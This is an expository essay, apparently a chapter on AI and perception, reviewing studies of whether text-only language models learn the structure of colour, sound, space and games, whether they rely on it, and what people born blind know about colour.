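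A machine capable of experience might not need a camera either. Jackson came to think that a person could know what seeing red is like without ever having seen it, since a false memory trace would be enough, and Lewis likewise allowed for "counterfeit traces" of the taste of Vegemite. In principle, then, an engineer could give such a machine the right internal state directly, and it would know what seeing red is like even if no light had ever reached it.

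The experiences would not necessarily make the machine better at answering questions, either. Chalmers expects a text-only model and a multimodal one to answer text questions about equally well if they are similar in design and size, powerful enough, and trained on the same information. If he is right, two models could give identical answers about tomatoes and green lamps even if only one had ever experienced a colour.

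## How much perceptual structure can be learned from words

Researchers can measure how closely a text-only model's internal states or answers match the similarities people perceive among colours, sounds or tastes. If understanding lies in structure and use, a model that understands colour must have most of this pattern of similarities, so finding none of it would count heavily against the claim that the model understands. Browning and LeCun would expect large gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone can see or do. Chalmers's middle position suggests a good match in the parts of a domain that consist of relations, though the model could still lack something that no such measurement would detect. Nothing about the result follows from Searle's argument, since it allows for perfect answers without any understanding.

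### Comparing two patterns of similarity

Models and people are hard to compare directly because a model's embedding for "red" may contain thousands of numbers, while a person's judgement is a mark on a scale. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. For every pair of items, the researcher measures how far apart the two are for people and for the model, then calculates how well the two lists of distances agree.

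Here is an invented example with four colours, which make six pairs. Rank 1 is the most similar pair and rank 6 the least similar.

| Pair (invented data) | Rank for people | Rank for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 1 |
| Red and green | 5 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 5 |
| Orange and green | 3 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 6 | 6 |
| Green and blue | 2 | 2 |

The only disagreement is about whether red is further from green or from blue. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, where n is the number of pairs:

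ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94

A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Another common measure, Kendall's tau, would give 0.87 for the same table, so scores from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

Four colours are too few for a real test. There are only 24 ways to assign four names to four embeddings, so a random assignment would get a perfect score at least one time in 24 on average. Eighteen colours make 153 pairs and allow more than six quadrillion assignments, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. The method also assumes that distance is the right relation to compare, and given Newman's objection, researchers have to justify that assumption.

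### Early results on colour, sound and place

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to 18 common English colour terms. They located each term in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that 51 people had given that name. To get the models' representation of each term, they put it into 366 simple sentences, such as "I have a red skirt", and averaged the resulting embeddings. The models included BERT and ELECTRA, two early language models trained only on text.

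BERT's best layer reached a Kendall's tau of 0.24, and ELECTRA's reached 0.23. These are low scores, but when the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. A much simpler system, fastText, which gives each word one fixed embedding, also reached 0.23, so the larger models had hardly any advantage on this measure.

Abdou and colleagues got a much stronger result by training a linear map, which predicts a colour's CIELAB coordinates from weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in the coordinates than a map trained on scrambled colours. Most of the relevant information was in 30 to 40 of the embedding's dimensions. Distances between whole embeddings also depend on the words' grammar and typical contexts, whereas a linear map can pick out the information about colour.

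In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models how similar two stimuli were. Each prompt described the stimuli in text, giving colours as hex codes, and included three human ratings as examples.

| Domain | Items compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
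| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three domains with the best scores all have a physical scale that people write about in numbers. Anyone who knows the decibel levels of eight tones can put them in order without having heard a sound. There is no such scale for the difference between an oboe and a clarinet, so a text-only model has to rely on what people have written about how they sound. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.46.

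The models' pitch ratings reflected octaves as well as the order of tones by frequency. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also rose sharply at that interval. When Marjieh and colleagues plotted the ratings so that similar tones were close together, the tones formed a spiral with one turn per octave. The models may have learned this from the many statements about octaves in writing about music, but they would still have learned the structure of a perceptual domain from words.

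Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of geography inside Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. On places left out of the probe's training, the largest model's states explained 91% of the variation in location. The figure was 86% for places in the United States and only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

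A probe can appear to find a map in a model that records only which country each place is in, because the probe itself can learn where the countries are and put each place near the middle of the right one. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. The average error more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the models had learned something like a map. They also warn that a model need not use everything a probe can read from it.

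### Newer measurements of colour

Later findings on colour are mixed. *Beyond Color Geometry* notes that other researchers have since reported findings related to those of Abdou and colleagues in more language models. But in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found that the match with CIELAB was weak and depended on where in the model they looked. They tested five text-only models and one that also takes images, using thousands of colour descriptions written by people in several languages. Their measure is related to representational similarity analysis and gives 1 for a perfect match.

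In most comparisons the models scored between 0 and 0.2. The score usually peaked in the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last one, which the model uses to predict the next word. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", scored three to four times as high as those without one, such as "dull teal". Yet a probe on one of the text-only models classified colours as warm or cool with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

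Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn how languages organise colour words, and that this organisation only weakly resembles how colours look. The probe's success suggests a somewhat more generous reading, that the models do contain information about colour but it is a small part of what they record about each phrase. Some of the mismatch also comes from the descriptions, since even a sighted reader could only guess which shade someone meant by "garden's darkest night". The models had at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

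These low scores don't contradict the correlation of 0.77 that Kawakita and colleagues reported between GPT-4's colour ratings and people's. That correlation was based on the model's answers, and a model may calculate an answer in many steps, which could use more than the distance between two embeddings.

### Human ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It compares how people and four models rated about 4,442 ordinary words, such as "flower" and "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms, with 829 participants, and the Lancaster Norms, with 3,500.

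The ratings cover 18 dimensions. Seven measure qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and the other five measure how much they experience it by moving the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants. They kept generating replies about having no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do.

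The models' average ratings correlated with people's above 0.5 on most non-sensory dimensions, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness. The correlations were significantly weaker on the sensory and motor dimensions. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people, and people with one another, to judge what counts as a good match. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves.

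| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall steeply from the top row to the bottom, as Browning and LeCun would expect. But every success on the sensory and motor dimensions came from GPT-4. On sight, touch and hand movements, its ratings were closer to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to one another. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because individual ratings are noisy, and a model that answers like an average person will often be closer to each of two people than they are to each other.

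Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare words on several dimensions at once. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, for instance, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance are included. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor dimensions. For the Google models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and motor dimensions.

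GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. If images help, the improvement should be largest on the dimensions most closely related to sight. The researchers measured how closely each dimension was related to sight by its correlation with ease of imagining in the human ratings, which was 0.69 for the visual dimension and 0.01 for taste. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation across dimensions in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

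This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks, but the models also differed in other ways, as in the colour-matching experiment. There was also no special benefit for colour. GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments exceeded the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colours and by 0.16 for pitch, where pictures should help little. Marjieh and colleagues, who reported these results, attribute the improvement to better training on text.

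The models that Xu and colleagues first tested are now old, and the ratings from OpenAI's models date from mid-2023. They repeated the test on the newer DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, gave ratings closer to people's than smaller ones did, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from one another.

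The follow-up by Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its similarity structure over all eleven sensory and motor dimensions correlated with people's at only 0.19. On the visual dimension, its ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, so training on images does not guarantee good ratings of how visual a word is. After further training on human ratings of English words, the overall correlation rose to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training on similar information presented as questions and answers helped very little.

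None of these results shows how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Ratings of this kind are also a limited test of any model, because they measure how much people associate a word with each sense, not how similar things are within a sense. A model could correctly rate "crimson" as highly visual without knowing that it is closer to scarlet than to pink, or get the rating wrong and still know where crimson belongs among the reds.

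In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the internal states of a text-only Llama 3 model instead of asking it for ratings. They gave the model definitions, such as a description of the moon, and recorded its state just before it produced the defined word. From these states they could predict how people rank things on many scales, such as animals by speed. The predictions correlated with people's ratings above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median of 0.82.

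The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. It chose the same object 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other. The largest gaps were in dimensions related to colour, followed by texture and shape. Some of this was unavoidable, because people had seen a photograph of a particular object, and a definition of a mug doesn't include the colour of the one in the photograph.

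### Telling a text-only model to see

The way researchers question a model may also hide some of what it has learned. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave image captions to text-only Qwen3 models and compared their internal states with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, for the matching pictures. They did the same with descriptions of sounds and a model trained only on audio.

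Their measure counts shared neighbours. For each caption i, they found the k captions with the most similar states in the language model, N(i), and for the matching picture, its k nearest neighbours in the vision model, N′(i). The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If three of a caption's ten neighbours correspond to neighbours of its picture, that caption contributes 0.3.

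The researchers preceded each caption with an instruction to imagine seeing the scene, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or no instruction. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal states over that text. The instruction to see moved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closer to the vision model and further from the audio model, and the instruction to hear had the opposite effect. Neither instruction helped when the researchers used only the model's states as it read the caption, so the improvement came from the text the model wrote.

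One caption named a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish was popular, and the caption's neighbours included a skink from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When instructed to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other foods, as the photograph's were.

Two controls suggest that accurate sensory detail improved alignment. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sensory words with neutral ones but kept the events the same, alignment dropped significantly. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered it. Larger models aligned better, and so did longer continuations, until they departed from the caption.

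The instruction also slightly improved answers about pictures. A vision model captioned the images in a standard test, and a text-only Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions alone. Its score rose from 64.78 to 67.14 when the prompt asked it to first imagine seeing the scene. Tasks such as calculation and translation did not benefit. The model still depended on captions from a system that had received the images, but the improvement suggests that a text-only model can have useful knowledge of how things look and not apply it until prompted.

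### A map of the night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked inside language models for a map of the night sky, which people know mainly by sight. Their 188 objects were 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it in the sky, none of which mentioned coordinates, and ran the sentences through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

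For each layer, the researchers kept the eight directions in which the model's internal states varied most and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere. They tested the map on each object after fitting it to all the others. In six of the seven models, the map explained 65–85% of the variation in position at the best layers, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with about 90 for random guessing. A fist at arm's length covers roughly 10 degrees of sky, so the decoded map would point to the right part of the sky but often to the wrong constellation.

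The map seems to be a sphere. Star catalogues give positions as coordinates like longitude and latitude, and a flat chart of them puts two neighbouring stars at opposite edges if they lie on either side of the zero line. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of this break in the eight directions. They also found no consistent relation between a star's place in the map and its distance from Earth. With more general sentences, such as ones about who discovered an object, the map nearly disappeared from those eight directions.

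The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in which the map was much harder to find. Yet when the researchers asked this model for the coordinates of stars and other objects, it placed over 70% of them to within 1 degree, and the other models that could reason before answering did similarly well. So a model can locate stars accurately even when such a map is hard to find in it, and models that have the map can give far more accurate positions than the researchers could read from it. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether or how the models use the map.

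### Why text has this structure, and where it falls short

None of these models received light from a star or a tomato, so the patterns must come from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this can happen, using the months of the year. Writers mention January and February together more often than January and July. How much more often two words i and j appear together than they would by chance is roughly

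log [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both in the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of finding each one. In Wikipedia, this quantity depends almost entirely on how many months apart the two are. March and May are related in much the same way as October and December.

Simple word-embedding programs compress a table of such quantities into a short list of numbers for each word. Karkada and colleagues prove that if only the gap between months matters, the two most important numbers for month m are proportional to

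cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

These are the coordinates of twelve equally spaced points on a circle. The remaining numbers follow faster waves of decreasing size, which add ripples to the circle. By the same reasoning, historical years form a curved line and the American states form something like a map. The researchers found these shapes both in simple embeddings and inside large language models.

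The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so such words can place the months on the circle. Colours may work similarly, since rust, embers and autumn leaves all connect red with orange. Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as a likely case, but their experiments were about time and space.

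If text arranges colours in this way, it does so less neatly than it arranges months. People also mention colours together for reasons other than similarity, and Abdou and colleagues found that colour terms that appeared more often in set combinations matched CIELAB less well. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones, possibly because people communicate about warm colours more efficiently.

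Text seems to be worst at conveying movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The later experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some support to a third possibility, that models have some of the information but do not use it when they rate words. Training GPT-4o-mini on Dutch sensory ratings, with none for movement, raised its agreement with people about movement from 0.11 to 0.35. The model therefore either drew on information it already had or learned from the sensory ratings how people use such scales.

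Even when people describe what they perceive, they often leave out what their listener can see. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a game in which a speaker and a listener both see three colour samples, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. "The darker blue" is enough for a listener who can see the samples, but someone who has only the transcript cannot tell whether it meant navy or a fairly pale blue next to an even paler one. Reading a million more transcripts of the same kind would not help them work out which it was in that round.

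## Whether models use the structure they contain

A language model can contain information that it does not use. A probe may read a star's position or a colour's lightness from the model's internal states even though nothing the model writes depends on that information. The information would then be like a car's odometer reading, which tracks how far the car has travelled but does not affect how it drives.

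Some of what probes find does not come from learning. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained linear probes to read the position on a game board from an untrained network with random settings. The probes got about 27% of the squares wrong, while guessing "empty" every time would get about half wrong. The network had received the game's moves as input, and even random calculations preserve traces of what goes into them. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found unused information in trained language models too. Vectors extracted from the models contained an error signal that could have helped the models adapt to examples in a prompt, but they did not use it in their later output.

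The maps of colours, cities and stars may therefore match the world only as a by-product of models tracking word statistics, which is the rival explanation Williams raised. The first step towards ruling it out is to test whether models use the maps at all.

### Two ways to test reliance

Researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether its output changes to match. Suppose they shift the state for "tomato" from red towards blue and leave the prompt alone. If the model relies on that state, its answers about which paint matches the tomato and how the tomato looks under a green lamp should become correct for a blue tomato. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

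An edit that doesn't change a model's output is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have edited the wrong thing. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) points out that the directions in a model's states that are best for detecting a concept often differ from those that influence its output. In its experiments, choosing directions for their influence instead improved median steering performance by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

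The other approach is to change the task so that only a coherent map would help. If a road on the way to work is closed, a driver who knows the town can find another route, but one who has only memorised the way gets lost. This test requires no access to the model's internal states, but it doesn't show why a model fails. A driver who gets lost may have no map, or may have a good one and have lost track of where she is on it.

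### Editing the board in Othello

The best-known intervention experiment used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million random games, written only as lists of squares such as "C4". The network was not given the rules or a picture of the board.

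The network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time on tests that included those games.

Linear probes could not read the board well, but slightly more complex ones got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the network's state until the probe showed a different disc on one square. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because after a single edit the next layer restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's running state to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from.

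If the network relied on this internal board, its predicted moves should be the legal ones for the edited position. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 when predictions made without the edit were judged against the edited board. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

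The network's predictions for the unreachable positions are very hard to explain by statistics about which moves follow which, since no game in the training data led to any of those positions. The network seems to calculate legal moves from its internal board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that simpler, linear probes could recover the board if pieces were labelled by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of as black or white. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a simple linear edit was then enough to change the model's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small network,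 but this result doesn't show whether the models use it.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The share of legal moves can be a misleading measure of success. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it keeps no record of the board.

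The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random wandering. All passed the usual checks. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

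The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid all the way to the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
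| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-route model's map contained nonexistent flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes with an accurate map.

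In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the same models and disagree about the random-route model. They could read the current intersection from its state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same goal but in different directions. They then edited the model's state to encode the other intersection in the pair. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the right move for the new position. It did so in only 8% of cases when the edit inserted a random intersection, and never without an edit.

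Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's mistakes to the way it represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a fairly small part of its internal state. On long rides that are still far from their goal, which training almost never included, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. These mistakes depend on which intersections overlap, which may be why they distort the reconstructed map more than random errors do. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, success on the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

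The shortest-route model had barely learned a map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection from it for only 12.7% of intersections, and edits to its represented position usually worked for only 14.9%. The earlier probe's 91% was an average over positions in the test routes, so it could be high even if many intersections were hard to read. The random-route model, by contrast, had learned a map but sometimes failed to use the right part of it. The models' performance on difficult detours alone is not enough to distinguish these two failures.

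The rival explanation fits the shortest-route model fairly well, since regularities in ordinary routes were enough to produce nearly perfect directions until something unusual happened. But the model still had a usable representation of direction. When the researchers edited the part of its state that encodes the bearing to the goal, it moved in the direction they chose, with a typical error of about 26 degrees.

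Another result from the random-route model is relevant to the maps of cities and colours. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the model's states, with 98.8% of the variation explained, but they do not claim that the model uses this layout. Their edits show that it uses its current position, the legal turns there and the direction of the goal, and a model could use all three without using the intersections' coordinates.

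### Orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task in another way. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, until its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in where a planet would be next. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to

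m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned to predict orbits by way of this law, a few examples should have been enough.

Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions, and it found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The task was possible, because a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

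However, a network that has learned more than statistics can still fail this test. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring positions as no more related than any other two, and even after training it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates, added some noise to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

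When the network was given 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from it almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The network with more positions predicted orbits better without representing the force precisely, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Because Liu and colleagues used probes, their results show what information the networks contain but not whether the networks use it in their calculations.

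An ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, so a network that relies on it has learned something about planets. But the network can answer fewer new questions with the ellipse than it could with the law of gravity. Similarly, a language model could have enough structure for colour to choose the right colour word for a tomato in daylight, but not enough to work out how the tomato would look under a green lamp.

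The Othello models give some support to this worry. When Vafa and colleagues trained them on new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Next-move prediction never requires a model to distinguish such boards, just as predicting the word "red" does not require it to distinguish crimson from scarlet. But the original training did help with other questions about the board. One network with that training identified which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same type of network without it.

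In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but even they could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. They apparently didn't recognise that it applied.

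### When a model has information and does not call on it

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They put an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing", in each cell of small grids, then gave four open language models long lists of words produced by wandering from cell to neighbouring cell. The models' internal states came to mirror the grid. The models could also continue the list with a valid word, but they struggled to do so in a reply when the list was in a user's message.

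The models also made little use of the layout in their internal states when a task required it. They saw several examples in which one word led to the word two cells below it, then had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the smaller grid, they scored only about 40%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they were able to learn the rule.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, report a similar contrast for ordinary words. They repeated an earlier experiment with people, giving 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asking for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. For "art", someone might say "painting", "awe" or "creativity". They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations.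 They then calculated how closely each model's mix of categories followed people's, word by word.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating words on 14 given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave many more verbal associations than people and mentioned internal states much less. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones when listing properties, but they were clearly closer when rating how strongly they related a word to colour, touch, emotion and so on.

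The abundance of verbal associations is expected if models rely on word statistics, and Chlapanis and colleagues attribute it to training on text prediction. The ratings show that this explanation is incomplete, because the models can provide much of the missing information when asked directly, but they do not draw on it as people do when answering freely.

The gap may also come from training. Developers train chat models to give helpful and rather formal answers, so a model may list "creativity" for "art" because it reads like a good answer, when a person would mention a concert she enjoyed. The experiment also tested only abstract nouns, so it does not measure how well models know that orange lies between red and yellow.

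Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal features of two of Google's Gemma models. For most kinds of dimension, they found features whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for some sensory dimensions on which the models' own ratings were poor. Since they picked the best match from a pool of candidates, some of that agreement may be due to chance. Artificially strengthening a sensory feature in the smaller model raised the share of properties about the senses and movement by 5.3%. The researchers treat this only as a check that they had labelled the feature correctly, because the effect of forcing a feature to a high value is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

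A model that fails to use information it has learned needs a different remedy from one that never learned it. Asking a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene, as Wang and colleagues did, can help only if the model has already learned something relevant about how things look. Otherwise, it would need different training data. The shortest-route taxi model, for example, would need more varied routes.

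### Interventions on colour

Few researchers have run intervention tests on colour in text-only models. Most published work on colour uses models that take images. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers showed such models photographs and replaced the vector for an object's real colour in the models' internal states with the vector for another colour. The models could then report a red object as blue, although the photograph had not changed.

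Editing a model's internal representation of colour does not always work, even if the model takes images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on pictures of colour words in coloured ink. Changing the written word in the model's internal state, for example from "red" to "blue", succeeded for every pair of words. Changing the ink colour succeeded in 36.67% of cases and on average had essentially no effect. So a model can receive colour directly from images and still represent it less distinctly than the words in them.

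The nearest equivalent for a text-only model is an experiment on days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's internal states for the seven possible answers form a loop. When the researchers moved the state along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. But when they moved it in a straight line across the middle, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

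Position on the loop affects the answers in an orderly way, so the loop is more than a pattern that a probe happens to find. The same experiment could be run on hues. If a text-only model relies on a circle of hues, moving its state along the circle from red to yellow should make it answer "orange" on the way. Zhou and colleagues note that interventions have mostly targeted features with separate values, such as singular and plural. Colours vary continuously, which may partly explain why such tests are scarce.

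Success would still not show that the circle represents colours rather than just colour words. To show that, researchers would need the kind of test Williams proposed. For example, they could move a model's state for white wine towards pale yellow, or towards the white of paper, and see which change improved its answers about how a glass of the wine looks on a white tablecloth.

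## What people who lack a sense know about it

Locke thought that a blind man could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that "yellow" describes how they feel. He would know a true sentence but be unable to use it. People born blind can show whether Locke was right, because what they know about colour must come from other people's words or their own reasoning. If they know only unconnected facts, there is less reason to expect more of a text-only model.

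The mistake about marigolds, at least, does not seem typical. Kim, Elli and Bedny cite the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985, in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). Kelli knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

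### What animals look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. The blind participants and the sighted laboratory group received cards with animal names in Braille or print. They ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height, then sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

Blind and sighted participants gave nearly identical average rankings of animals by size and height. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. The blind participants made fewer distinctions between animals of similar size, and only the sighted participants consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants.

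The researchers also wanted to know how easily sighted people can put each feature into words, so they asked them to label their piles. If the labels for an animal contain N words in total, and word i occurs nᵢ times, the score is

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

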